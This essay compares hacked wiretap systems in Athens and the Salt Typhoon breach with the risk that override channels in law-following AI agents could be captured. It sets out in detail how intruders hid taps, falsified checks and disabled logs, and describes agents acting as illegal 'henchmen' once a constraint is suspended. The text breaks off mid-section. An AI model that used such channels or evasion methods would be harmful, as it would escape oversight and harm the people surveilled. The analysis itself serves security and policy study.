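# What hacked wiretap systems show about the risk that AI override channels will be stolen

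## Wiretap functions, AI override channels and what counts as capture

In lawful interception, commonly called wiretapping, a carrier such as a telephone company or internet provider copies communications for the state under legal authority. In a digital network, the tap is a software function inside the carrier's equipment, and the carrier's staff turn it on.

That function is a sanctioned access channel, meaning a way into a system that is deliberately built to give an authorised party powers ordinary users lack. A hotel's master key is another. Such channels bypass protections that everyone else has to respect, which makes them both useful and worth stealing. In Athens in 2004–05, intruders used a carrier's intercept function against its customers. In 2024 Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials attribute to the Chinese state, apparently compromised the path that American carriers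 had set up for law enforcement, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

Both breaches are relevant to the design of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some legal scholars want these agents to refuse to break the law, no matter who gives the order. If developers build them that way, a developer or a government may want a way to suspend the refusal, and that would also be a sanctioned access channel.

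### How a lawful tap works

To start a wiretap, a police force or security service obtains a court order or its country's equivalent and serves it on the carrier. A small group of carrier staff then enter into the network the identity to follow (a telephone number, SIM card or account), the dates, and the police monitoring facility that should receive the results. When the target next makes or receives a call, the switch, the computer that connects callers, copies the conversation and sends it to that facility as it happens, without the callers noticing.

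The police can receive the content of a communication, which is what people said or wrote, and data about the communication, which covers who tried to reach whom, when, whether the attempt succeeded, and often where the target was. Some warrants cover only the data, and then the carrier has to leave out the content. ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Handover interface for the lawful interception of telecommunications traffic* (2018), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, separates the exchange between carrier and police into three ports: HI1 for orders and other administration, HI2 for data about the communication, and HI3 for content.

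The copying often happens deep in the network. According to 3GPP's *Handover interface for Lawful Interception (LI)*, a standard from the international body for mobile networks, interception may require functions in the switches and routers that carry everybody's calls. Someone who gains control of such a function can in principle wiretap any subscriber the switch serves. Even someone who can only read the wiretap orders learns whom the police are watching.

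### What carriers have to build

In the United States the duty comes from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). Its central section, *Assistance capability requirements*, requires carriers to have four capabilities for use under a court order or other lawful authorisation. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, isolate that subscriber's call data, and deliver both to a place outside its own premises. It must also do this unobtrusively, protecting other people's communications and the secrecy of the tap. Congress gave carriers four years to comply. The act also requires the Attorney General to estimate how many taps agencies might need to run at once, and carriers must have capacity for that number.

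No agency may use the act to dictate a particular design. A carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. The act also exempts "information services", but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, extended the act to broadband and internet telephony. Internet providers were among the companies that Salt Typhoon later targeted (Reason, 2024).

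A separate section, *Systems security and integrity*, also on govinfo, addresses misuse by allowing a tap inside the carrier's premises to start only with lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's own officers or employees. The FCC's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021) makes a named senior officer or employee responsible for ensuring this. American law therefore doesn't let the police start such a tap from their own desks. This rule binds people, but whether an intruder could make the software start a tap with no employee involved depends on the engineering.

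European requirements go into more detail. ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Requirements of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) builds on a resolution the Council of the European Union passed in January 1995, and it takes effect only where national law adopts it. But SIST's *Lawful Interception (LI)* (2019), the Slovenian standards body's edition of a related ETSI standard, describes interception as usually mandatory for operating any telecommunication service. Under the ETSI requirements, the carrier must deliver the target's communications in real or near-real time, exclude whatever falls outside the warrant, and remove any encryption it applied. It may not monitor the results or keep a permanent recording of them.

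Much of the ETSI document concerns secrecy and record-keeping. The carrier must involve as few staff as possible and hide from everyone else which identities are being intercepted and how many. Callers and unauthorised people must not be able to detect a tap. In networks that run as software on shared computers, the same applies to the hardware's suppliers and to unauthorised people with access to the software layer that controls those computers. The carrier must also record every activation of the interception function, "including any activation or application caused by faulty or unauthorized input". Depending on national rules, the record may show the target, the start and end, the facility that received the results, the member of staff and the warrant. The record must be tamper-proof, and only nominated staff may read it.

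If a carrier's ordinary engineers cannot detect a tap, they cannot report one that nobody ordered. Catching misuse then depends heavily on the log and on the few people with permission to open it.

The computer security expert Nicholas Weaver wrote in 2015 that any telephone switch sold in the United States must include a tapping capability (quoted in Reason). European states usually impose a similar duty, and manufacturers sell the same families of equipment in many countries. Switches sold around the world therefore contain the function, whether or not the carrier asked for it.

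### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which includes extortion, fraud and sabotage. Making an agent loyal to its principal (the person or body that gives it instructions) doesn't prevent these crimes when the principal wants them committed. O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal agent with no respect for law an "AI henchman". It obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good.

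A law-following agent would be loyal within the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026) describe it as an agent that refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. In a short public version of the argument, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (*AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, 2025) stress that the agent must obey the law even when someone tells it not to.

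O'Keefe and colleagues think this matters most in government. An aspiring dictator today needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to go along with the plan, and some of them may not, whereas AI henchmen would. In one of the 2025 article's invented scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI hacking agents to assassinate the rival candidate. Law-following agents would be designed to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues would require an agent to pass a test of law-following before anyone could deploy it in a government post where lawlessness would be especially dangerous.

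The proposal is to give AI agents a general disposition to obey the law. Programmers would not need to translate statutes into code, because language models can already read and reason about law as lawyers write it. A disposition acquired in training does not come with a way to turn it off, so somebody would have to add an override.

### Exceptions, and the override channel

The proposal does not demand perfect obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues put core parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law well ahead of niche rules. For at least some laws, they think an agent should probably sometimes be capable of acts that it predicts may be unlawful, because it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts and because legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. The 2026 proceedings take the same position, drawing on research into how people chafe at perfect enforcement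 even of laws they approve of. A sample rule in the 2025 article would forbid anyone to possess an agent that is not law-following "except under the following circumstances", but the article gives only an ellipsis where the circumstances would be listed.

All of these exceptions concern how strict the agent's own judgement should be, or who may own an unconstrained agent. An override channel is something more specific, a sanctioned access channel in an AI agent through which a developer or government can suspend a constraint, such as the refusal to break the law. With the override on, the agent could recognise an act as illegal and carry it out anyway. Exercising ordinary state powers does not require an override. A valid warrant makes a search lawful, so a law-following police agent could help with the search with every constraint in place.

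Governments would want an override channel mostly because agents will get the law wrong. The proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakenly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the allied troops relying on it. The 2025 article considers an agent whose reading of the legal materials leads it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". Because such an agent might reject the president's reading of the law, the article discusses whether a law requiring such agents would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. A government that repeatedly faced such refusals, perhaps in an emergency, would have an obvious reason to ask for a way to override them.

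The problem with an override is who would control it. In the 2032 scenario, the president is among the likeliest people to do so, and an agent is a henchman for as long as its constraint is suspended. O'Keefe and colleagues already worry about much weaker forms of central control. If a single district judge could change how every law-following agent reads a law, they expect growing pressure on the judiciary to use that power, and they suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. They also would not let an agent treat the chance of a presidential pardon as a reason to think an act is legal. An override seems hard to reconcile with that caution, because its holder could get the illegal act without winning any legal argument.

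Two current disputes are similar to the one over AI overrides, but not the same. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares the proposed AI Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. A kill switch stops an agent, though, whereas an override would free it to do more. The other dispute is between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* recounts that the Pentagon insisted on having commercial AI available for "all lawful purposes", Anthropic refused, and the administration ended the contract. The Pentagon wanted the company's own restrictions removed, which would not have changed the law. Still, the episode makes it easier to believe that a government would press for an override if the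 law-following constraint got in its way. Galligan, in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, expects such pressure to spread, with every agency demanding its own exception to an AI system's limits.

### What counts as capture

Capture means any use or reading of a sanctioned access channel by someone who is not entitled to it or who exceeds their entitlement. A hotel with electronic master cards can illustrate its four forms.

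| Form | What happens | In the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion | Someone alters the machinery of the channel so that it works without its checks | A burglar reprograms the door locks to open for a blank card and log nothing |
| Impersonation | Someone poses as an authorised user, with stolen credentials or a forged request | A thief opens rooms with a housekeeper's stolen card |
| Exposure | Someone only reads the channel's records | A visitor photographs the list of rooms that hotel security is watching |
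| Overreach | An insider or authorised party goes beyond the permission given | A housekeeper who came to change the sheets reads the guest's letters |

One break-in can involve several of these. An intruder might log in with a stolen password, read the list of targets, and then alter the software so they can get back in unnoticed.

The wiretap rules address impersonation, overreach, exposure and subversion, but not equally well. Against impersonation, ETSI requires proof of authority before results go to a monitoring facility, and it lets national rules require a record of which staff member entered an order. An intruder with good enough stolen credentials can satisfy both requirements. A warrant reference in the log helps to reveal overreach if someone compares the log with the warrants. The secrecy rules are meant to prevent exposure. Subversion is the hardest to guard against by rule,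 because the intruder changes the software that requires authorisation and writes the log.

The forms also differ in how they would affect an AI agent. A foreign intelligence service that reads a carrier's list of targets learns which of its spies are under surveillance, a serious loss even if the service never listens to a call. Reading the records of an override might reveal a secret operation, but it would not make any agent break the law. Subversion, impersonation and overreach could make an agent do so. But overreach is possible only where permission has limits. If a government held an override on no stated terms, nothing it did with the override would count as overreach, however bad the result.

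The two breaches show that intruders can capture wiretap channels even under rules written to prevent it. They do not give a base rate, meaning how often capture occurs among all comparable channels over a given time, because carriers all over the world run intercept functions and the ones that nobody breaks into do not make the news. The likelihood that someone would capture an AI override also depends on what a thief would have to steal. Depending on how the developer built the override, that could be a secret key, an operator's login or a separate version of the model.

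## Athens, 2004–05: how an intercept function was turned against a carrier's customers

In Athens the intruders subverted the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. They rewrote the software so that the switches tapped phones without an order and kept no record of it. The carrier did not know that it was tapping customers, including the prime minister. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, gives the most detailed public account of the method. They read hundreds of pages of testimony from a Greek parliamentary inquiry, along with technical documents, and interviewed experts and people close to the case.

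### Half of a wiretap system

Vodafone Greece ran its network on AXE exchanges, large telephone switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Two pieces of software in these exchanges handle lawful taps. When a court order arrives, the carrier's staff fill in an on-screen form in the interception management system (IMS), which stores the request and passes it to the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES). The RES then copies the call and sends the copy down a line that the police use.

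The IMS lists the taps that staff have requested, and the RES lists the taps that are running. Every lawful tap starts as a request, so the lists should match. An auditor can compare them to find any tap in the RES that has no request behind it, which is a strong sign that someone started it illegally.

Vodafone had only the RES. Ericsson sold the IMS as an optional extra, and Vodafone had little reason to buy it, because Greece had not yet issued the presidential decree that would let the authorities order taps of this kind through the carriers. A Wall Street Journal article, quoted in the security expert Bruce Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006), put the price of the hardware, software and passwords needed to activate interception at millions of dollars. But in early 2003, according to Prevelakis and Spinellis, Vodafone's technicians upgraded the exchanges to a new release of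 Ericsson's software, which included the RES. The journalist James Bamford dates the delivery to 31 January 2002 in *A Death in Athens* (The Intercept, 2015). Either way, the exchanges now contained working code for tapping calls but lacked the IMS, which orders taps and keeps a record of them.

The two companies later disagreed about whether Vodafone knew this. Vodafone said its top managers in Greece had never heard about the function from Ericsson, and its technical division had received no special briefing. Ericsson's head in Greece, Bill Zikou, testified that Ericsson had informed Vodafone through its sales force and its manuals. Prevelakis and Spinellis cite a letter from Ericsson that accompanied the upgrade and listed the RES. Both accounts could be true, since managers may never see a line in a manual or a covering letter.

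The Intercept probably gives too much weight to the missing IMS, which it treats as the opening the intruders needed because without it there was no audit trail. The carrier ran no lawful taps through the RES, so an alert technician who saw even one number on its list would have known something was wrong. The intruders therefore had to keep their numbers off that list, and once they had, a comparison with the IMS would not have found them either. The missing IMS may have mattered more for staffing, since a carrier that runs no wiretaps presumably has nobody whose job is to check for illegal ones.

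### The rogue software

AXE exchanges can run for decades without a restart, because a restart would cut off calls and block access to emergency services. Engineers therefore need to change the software while it is running. The release Vodafone used in 2004 consisted of about 1,760 blocks of code, each with a small spare space called a correction area. To change what a block does, an engineer overwrites one instruction with a jump to the correction area, which holds the new instructions.

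The intruders used this ordinary repair mechanism. They patched 29 of the blocks, according to Ericsson officials who testified to the parliamentary inquiry. Investigators later found the patches only as machine code, the binary form that a processor runs, and worked backwards to approximate the original program. Their reconstruction came to about 6,500 lines of PLEX, the specialised language used for AXE software.

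The patches let the exchange start a tap through the RES without a request from the IMS. When a targeted phone made or received a call, the exchange set up the same kind of connection as in a lawful tap, but sent the copy to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, which investigators came to call shadow phones. The software also sent the shadow phones text messages with the target's location and other details of the call. Tapping calls inside the exchange also avoided encryption, because the network encrypted calls on the radio link between handset and base station but not within Vodafone's core network.

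A technician doing routine maintenance had several chances to notice all this, and the rogue software dealt with each of them.

| What could have revealed the taps | What the rogue software did |
|---|---|
| The exchange's official register of tapped numbers | Stored the numbers in two hidden areas of memory instead |
| The command that lists the active blocks of code | Left the blocks related to interception out of the list |
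| Checksums, short codes that show whether a block has changed | Probably altered the command that prints them, so that the blocks looked untouched |
| The log of administrators' commands, and the alarm that goes off if someone disables the log | Disabled both whenever an innocuous command ended in six extra spaces |

The row on checksums is an inference, because Prevelakis and Spinellis do not know why the standard check before an upgrade failed to expose the patches. They suspect that the intruders had tampered with it. The detail about the six spaces comes from a report by ADAE, the Greek communications privacy regulator. Typing the spaces also gave access to the interception subsystem's commands. The intruders also created a new user name and password, which gave them a way back into the exchange.

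Software of this kind is a rootkit, a program that alters an operating system and hides the change. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier rootkit on a special-purpose machine such as a telephone switch. ETSI requires carriers to record every activation of the intercept function, authorised or not, but a record stored on the same machine as a rootkit offers little protection against it.

### From the Olympics to the failed text messages

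The preparations started about two months before the Athens Olympics, which opened on 13 August 2004. Someone opened accounts for five of the shadow phones between 6 and 9 June and registered the other nine on 4 August. The intruders installed their software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August, and from 9 to 11 August they entered the numbers to be tapped.

According to ADAE's findings, as The Intercept reports them, the intruders removed some of the software on 28 September, after the Paralympics, and installed new software less than a week later. At the end of October they added a fourth exchange but did not use it for monitoring.

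The intruders tapped about 100 phones; ADAE eventually counted 106. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, Greece's European commissioner and senior navy staff. Peace activists, members of civil rights and antiglobalisation groups, and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy were also targets. The Independent's *Greek government admits scale of its own 'Watergate' scandal* adds journalists and several Arab businessmen. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unknown how many of the calls the intruders recorded or even listened to.

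The intruders accidentally gave themselves away when they updated their software on the evening of 24 January 2005. The update interfered with the forwarding of text messages, so messages from another operator's network went undelivered. The exchange generated an automatic failure report, and customers complained. Vodafone thought the fault was odd but fairly harmless and asked Ericsson to look into it.

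Ericsson's engineers began with the exchange's dumps, which are copies of all its programs and data, saved at regular intervals mostly for recovery after a crash. In them the engineers found the two hidden areas of memory that held the tapped numbers, and then the rogue programs. The intruders had falsified what a technician would see at the exchange's controls, but apparently not the dumps. Older dumps showed how long the tapping had lasted and which numbers it had covered. They also contained data about the tapped calls, including who had called whom, when and for how long, but none of the conversations.

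Ericsson told Vodafone on 4 March that it had found unauthorised software. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the next day Giorgos Koronias, the chief executive of Vodafone Greece, ordered them to remove it. On 10 March, the day the decree on lawful interception finally took effect, Koronias briefed the minister of public order and the director of the prime minister's political office.

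The public learned of the tapping eleven months later, when three ministers disclosed it at a press conference in February 2006 and admitted that a secret investigation had failed to identify the culprits. The Independent reported that the government also had to concede that Vodafone, not the state, had discovered the taps. Vodafone had not been looking for them, and without the faulty update the operation, which had already gone unnoticed for more than five months, could have gone on much longer.

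Prevelakis and Spinellis think Vodafone already had the information it needed to find the taps sooner. Its call records included both the targets' calls and the calls to the shadow phones, and a statistical comparison might have shown that the two were correlated. Telephone companies already ran such analyses for marketing.

### Evidence that disappeared

Koronias defended the removal order as a way to protect customers' privacy, but it lost the best chance of catching the intruders. While the taps were running, the police could have located the shadow phones by their signals and watched whoever was using them. Prevelakis and Spinellis judged that removing the software almost certainly warned the intruders. Ioannis Korantis, the head of EYP, the Greek intelligence service, told the parliamentary inquiry that the "string" that could have led to the culprits "broke" once the software was off.

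One entry in the timeline by Prevelakis and Spinellis complicates this criticism. It records that the shadow phones made no calls after 4 March, the day of Ericsson's warning and four days before the removal order. The entry may refer only to outgoing calls, which were rare anyway. But if all use of the phones stopped that day, the intruders may have heard about the discovery almost as soon as Vodafone did. They would then have needed a source inside Vodafone or Ericsson, and leaving the software running would have helped the police less than Korantis supposed.

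Other evidence disappeared in more ordinary ways. The exchanges kept their log of administrators' commands for only five days, because it shared disk space with billing data, which Vodafone considered much more important. Any trace of the August installation in that log was gone long before anyone looked. In February 2005, a routine upgrade of one exchange erased its copy of the rogue software before anyone knew the software existed. In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which its staff reached the exchange management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy.

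The visitors' books were probably a more serious loss. A state report found that the last person to access the exchange at the time of the faulty update had been given a visitor's badge. The sign-in book might have recorded a name for that person, real or false. Vodafone routinely destroyed such books after six months, and it destroyed this one on schedule even though investigators were already at work.

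The Greek authorities handled the case badly too. Police could have seized the equipment but seem to have worried about disrupting the telephone network, so they interviewed employees and took what Vodafone gave them. Vodafone reported the matter to the office of the prime minister, who was among the victims, and nobody at the company went directly to the police or to ADAE.

ADAE, the regulator, had begun work only in 2003 and was weak. In its annual report for 2006, *Έκθεση Πεπραγμένων Έτους 2006*, its president complained that it had few staff and no financial autonomy, and that it sometimes had to stand idle at critical moments while waiting for ministries' approval. It had asked for powers to inspect suppliers of electronic equipment and to certify imported surveillance-related software. With those powers, the regulator might have learned that the RES was in Vodafone's exchanges before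 the intruders used it.

### The fines on Vodafone

In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million. It ruled that the company had failed to protect its network adequately against the unknown hackers (The Independent, *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*) and had obstructed the investigation by not disclosing the surveillance system (The Register, *Vodafone fined €76m over Greek wiretap scandal*, 2006). A news report archived by News Sniffer, which tracks changes to online articles, breaks the fine down into €15 million for the obstruction and €503,000 for each of the 106 phones. Those sums come to about €68 million, so the breakdown is incomplete or wrong.

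Vodafone called the fine "illegal, unfair and baseless" and promised to fight it (Middleton (2006), in *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal*). In October 2007 the telecoms regulator, a separate body, fined the company another €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules (Belic (2007), in *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*). The larger fine was later reduced to €50 million, according to Papageorgiou (2019), in *The Greek wiretapping scandal and the false promise of intelligence cooperation*. Its source is a 2013 news report with a headline about ADAE imposing the fine "anew", which suggests that the original decision had been overturned after Vodafone challenged it.

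Prevelakis and Spinellis thought the authorities lost the goodwill of Vodafone and Ericsson by treating them as defendants instead of victims, which made the investigation harder. They also warned that punishing a carrier for a break-in encourages other carriers to keep quiet about theirs. That worry is fair in general, but the finding of obstruction concerned what Vodafone did after the break-in.

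### Insiders and contractors

Whoever wrote the software knew PLEX and the inner workings of AXE exchanges very well. Few people have that expertise, but many of them were in Athens, as current or former developers at a local company, Intracom Telecom. It had been writing a considerable part of the AXE software under contract to Ericsson for about 15 years.

Suspicion also fell on Intracom because one of the four exchanges stood on its main campus, and visitors had to pass through Intracom's gates to reach it. After Vodafone destroyed its own visitor book for the exchange, investigators were left with Intracom's gate records, which would not show a visit by Intracom's own employees. The proposed motive is less convincing. Intracom was a major supplier to OTE, Greece's dominant telephone company, which was majority state-owned. Intracom might therefore have wanted to know whether the new government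 would undo deals made under the old one. On this theory, the taps on activists and Arab businessmen were decoys. Steven Cherry and Harry Goldstein's sidebar to the article by Prevelakis and Spinellis presents the theory as speculation, and no direct evidence for it has come out since.

The other local suspects were Vodafone's employees. Prevelakis and Spinellis accept that inside help would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of it and thought the intruders could have done everything remotely. In a 2006 report, however, ADAE called the participation of Vodafone insiders "absolutely necessary" for certain phases, according to an article from the Greek newspaper Kathimerini that Neos Kosmos republished. The Register's *Greek mobile wiretap scandal unpicked* also says the intruders probably had physical access to control terminals at several exchanges.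 The visitor's badge is consistent with physical access, although it could point to an outsider whom somebody let in.

Much of the speculation about an insider has centred on Costas Tsalikidis, the company's head of network planning, who died on 9 March 2005, the day after the removal order. According to ADAE, he had accepted delivery of the upgrade containing the RES. The coroner ruled his death a suicide. His family believes he was murdered because he had discovered the taps, and two coroners who re-examined the records at the family's request in 2011 disputed the original findings. The European Court of Human Rights later found the Greek inquiry into the death inadequate and awarded the family $59,000, Courthouse News reported. Nobody has established that Tsalikidis took part in the tapping. His job made him as likely to discover it as to assist it, so his death is poor evidence that he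 did either.

### The trail to the US embassy

American intelligence was a suspect from the beginning. The 14 shadow phones had connected through four antennas in central Athens, each with a range of about two kilometres. The US embassy was inside that area, but so were many other buildings. The stronger evidence came from the phones themselves.

Investigators traced four of the phones to a June 2004 purchase at a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens. The shop's manager recognised the wife of William Basil, a CIA officer working at the embassy under diplomatic cover. At least one of the phones was also linked directly to the embassy, though accounts differ on how. The Intercept reports that someone moved a SIM card from a shadow phone into a handset registered to the embassy, while Kathimerini's account in Neos Kosmos says a shadow handset was used with an embassy SIM card. Investigators found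 more than 40 calls between this phone and the embassy, including calls to its main number, the Marine guard and the FBI office.

In February 2015 the investigating magistrate, Dimitris Foukas, issued an international warrant for Basil's arrest. *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Greek Reporter, 2015) gives the charge as felony espionage and counts three of the four Piraeus phones as shadow phones. Kathimerini adds a charge of breaking communications privacy laws. NATO allies had almost never sought the arrest of an American intelligence officer. Basil had left Greece and retired long before the warrant. Greek sources say he had earlier told an Athens lawyer he was willing to answer questions, but dropped the idea once his name leaked to the press. Relatives on the island of Karpathos, where he spent part of his childhood, insist that he would never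 have spied on Greece.

Prosecutors finished a further report in June 2015 and left the next step to a judicial council. In October 2016 another prosecutor, Maria-Sofia Vaitsi, proposed that Basil stand trial for spying, according to *GREECE*, the civil liberties group Statewatch's summary of a Greek news report. His whereabouts were unknown at the time. No trial is known to have taken place, so the evidence may never have been tested in court.

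That evidence links the embassy to the phones much more strongly than it links Basil to the rogue software. A former CIA colleague told Bamford that officers in Athens bought untraceable phones all the time, so Basil could have supplied these without knowing what they were for. Bamford also suggests that Basil may have been more a careless spy than a key figure. The carelessness has also prompted suspicion that the operation was made to look American. In 2006 a reader of Schneier's blog mentioned a theory that another state had designed it that way in case anyone found it. Another state could easily have placed the phones near the embassy, but it would have found it much harder to fake dozens of calls on a phone or SIM card registered to the embassy.

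### A tapping operation that outlived its permission

Bamford's 2015 investigation for The Intercept, with Kathimerini, offers an explanation for why the Americans were in the network. His main source is an unnamed former senior US intelligence official involved in the operation. By this account, the US National Security Agency (NSA) installed the taps for the Olympics with the Greek government's knowledge and approval. The Greeks identified suspected terrorist networks, and the NSA promised to switch the system off after the Games. The source said the NSA did so, but "they didn't take it away and they turned it back on", this time to target senior Greek officials. The NSA had not told the CIA's station chief in Athens, who learned of it only when a Greek official called to complain.

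Several facts fit this story. Some software was removed on 28 September and new software was installed days later, which looks a lot like a system being turned off and on again. NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden show that the agency planned to work with EYP at the Games. One of them records that the NSA's hacking unit carried out operations "against Greek communications providers" in preparation. A 2012 presentation from the same leak covers ways to exploit foreign lawful intercept systems, so the agency was interested in the technique by then.

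There was also a motive for informal permission. American officials had been alarmed that the Greek services could intercept so little. The Greek public order ministry met the three mobile carriers in December 2003 to discuss lawful interception, but an election was due in March and the interception decree was politically awkward, so the Games began without it. A secret arrangement would have filled the gap, but it would have been illegal under Greek law.

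The most important claim is that Greece agreed to the taps and the NSA then restarted them, and it still rests largely on one anonymous American. Unnamed Greek sources told Bamford that American officials had asked for permission to activate the intercept function and that the government agreed. When Kathimerini put the American's account to a former high-ranking Greek official, he or she replied, "That makes sense. I'm not surprised", which does not confirm it. The NSA and CIA declined to comment, and Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, would not discuss it. The Snowden document about Greek providers is good evidence of hacking, but the sentence Bamford quotes does not mention Vodafone or the RES.

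Papageorgiou describes an agreement under which the Americans would watch only groups that EYP had linked to terrorism, and only during the Games, and argues that they broke both conditions. This is not independent confirmation, because much of it relies on Aggelos Petropoulos, the Kathimerini reporter who worked with Bamford. Papageorgiou's own argument for a state culprit is that the software resembled Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, in its careful construction and in how long it escaped notice. That is evidence of a well-resourced author, but it does little to show that the author was the NSA rather than another intelligence service or a group of very good AXE programmers.

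The dates of the individual taps could help to test Bamford's account, in which the system targeted suspected terrorists during the Games and politicians afterwards. Prevelakis and Spinellis report that the intruders entered numbers from 9 to 11 August, but not which numbers. The Independent reports that all 106 users, including Prime Minister Karamanlis, were tapped from just before the Games. If his number was entered by 11 August, either the Americans were breaking the agreement before the opening ceremony or there was no such agreement. The old dumps from which investigators recovered the full list of numbers may well show when his was entered.

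The kind of capture this was depends on who did it. If a rival service, a contractor or a group of insiders did it uninvited, Athens was only subversion. The remedies would then be technical: keeping an unused tapping function out of the exchange, storing the logs on a separate machine, and checking the code against a trusted copy.

If Bamford is right, the case was also partly overreach by a partner that the government had invited in for a limited purpose and time. The NSA would still have been subverting Vodafone's exchanges from the first day, because the permission had no basis in Greek law and, as far as anyone knows, did not come from Vodafone. Stronger technical protection might not have prevented this, since the government could have helped the NSA get past it. The government had no way to check that the taps were gone after the Games. It had the NSA's word, and its own intelligence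 service, by Korantis's account, lacked the technical skill to monitor mobile calls effectively. A developer or government that lent an AI override to an ally for an emergency could be in the same position, unless it could withdraw the access itself and verify that no copy remained.

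## Salt Typhoon: what intruders reached in American carriers' wiretap systems

The Wall Street Journal first reported the American breach on 5 October 2024. In *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack*, Krouse, Volz and colleagues (2024) reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had entered the networks of many US broadband providers, "potentially accessing information" from the systems used for court-authorised wiretaps. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the hackers might have had access to that equipment for months or longer. The hackers had also reached more general internet traffic.

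The victims included AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and some providers outside the United States, The Wall Street Journal reported, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon*. The Journal's sources thought the hackers might have affected the systems for domestic wiretaps, but didn't know whether the systems for foreign intelligence were affected too.

The American case has no public account comparable to the one from Athens, where investigators recovered the intruders' code and a parliamentary inquiry took testimony about it. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* noted that the hackers' methods, and the specific systems and data they had targeted, were still undisclosed. Government agencies have since published a lot about the methods, but very little about what happened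 inside the wiretap systems. The evidence on that consists of a few short official statements, one briefing by anonymous officials, and press reports.

### What officials have confirmed

On 25 October 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, confirmed that they were investigating unauthorised access to commercial telecommunications networks by people affiliated with China. In a joint statement on 13 November, they said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some material that was "subject to" court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

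The agencies expected to learn more as the investigation continued. In April 2025 the FBI asked the public for tips and pointed to a reward of up to $10 million, but it described the same three losses in nearly the same words. If investigators had learned more about the wiretap material by then, they did not make it public.

The most informative official account of the wiretap systems comes from a press briefing on 3 December 2024. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* reports that a senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had accessed the "CALEA environment", the equipment carriers maintain to meet their wiretapping duties. The official added that the hackers did not necessarily get in that way at every victim. At two victims, forensic analysis indicated that they had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system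 and the devices around it.

According to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*, officials at the same briefing also said earlier press reports had wrongly presented the wiretap system as the hackers' focus, when it was "one of several targets". The complaint is fair for much of the later commentary but less fair to the Journal, whose opening paragraphs were heavily hedged and mentioned the other traffic too.

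The FBI's claim establishes only that the wiretap system was not the entry point at two victims. It could still have been the entry point at others. The Intercept reported that month that the FBI had disputed the idea that CALEA was the only "vector", which leaves open that it was one of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) that it was "widely believed" that CALEA's requirements had made the attack possible. If that means the hackers came in through the wiretap system, it is wrong for at least two victims.

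The FBI has an interest here because it relies on CALEA wiretaps and would not want Congress to conclude that the wiretap systems let the hackers in. But it admitted the embarrassing fact that the hackers reached those systems, and it bases its claim about the order of events on forensic evidence from particular networks.

It is also unclear how many wiretap systems the hackers reached. The officials' statements support a count of at least two. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) seems to imply at least nine, since it describes the group as having accessed at least nine US telecom firms "and their systems that facilitate legal access requests", but the officials' statements don't support a number that high.

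### The route through the routers

NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) is a detailed advisory that American agencies published in August 2025 with partners from a dozen other countries. It draws on investigations in several countries through July 2025. The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon because security companies define the group differently, and say only that the activity they describe partially overlaps with it. The advisory therefore describes how these hackers usually work and does not reconstruct what they did at AT&T or Verizon.

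The intruders usually started with routers, the devices that direct traffic within and between networks, and other equipment at a network's edge. They got in through publicly known flaws. The agencies had seen no use of zero-days, flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. One flaw, catalogued in 2023, let an outsider skip the login on the web interface of certain Cisco routers and create a new administrator account. Another dated from 2018. Intruders could log in to some devices without exploiting a flaw, because the username and password were both "cisco".

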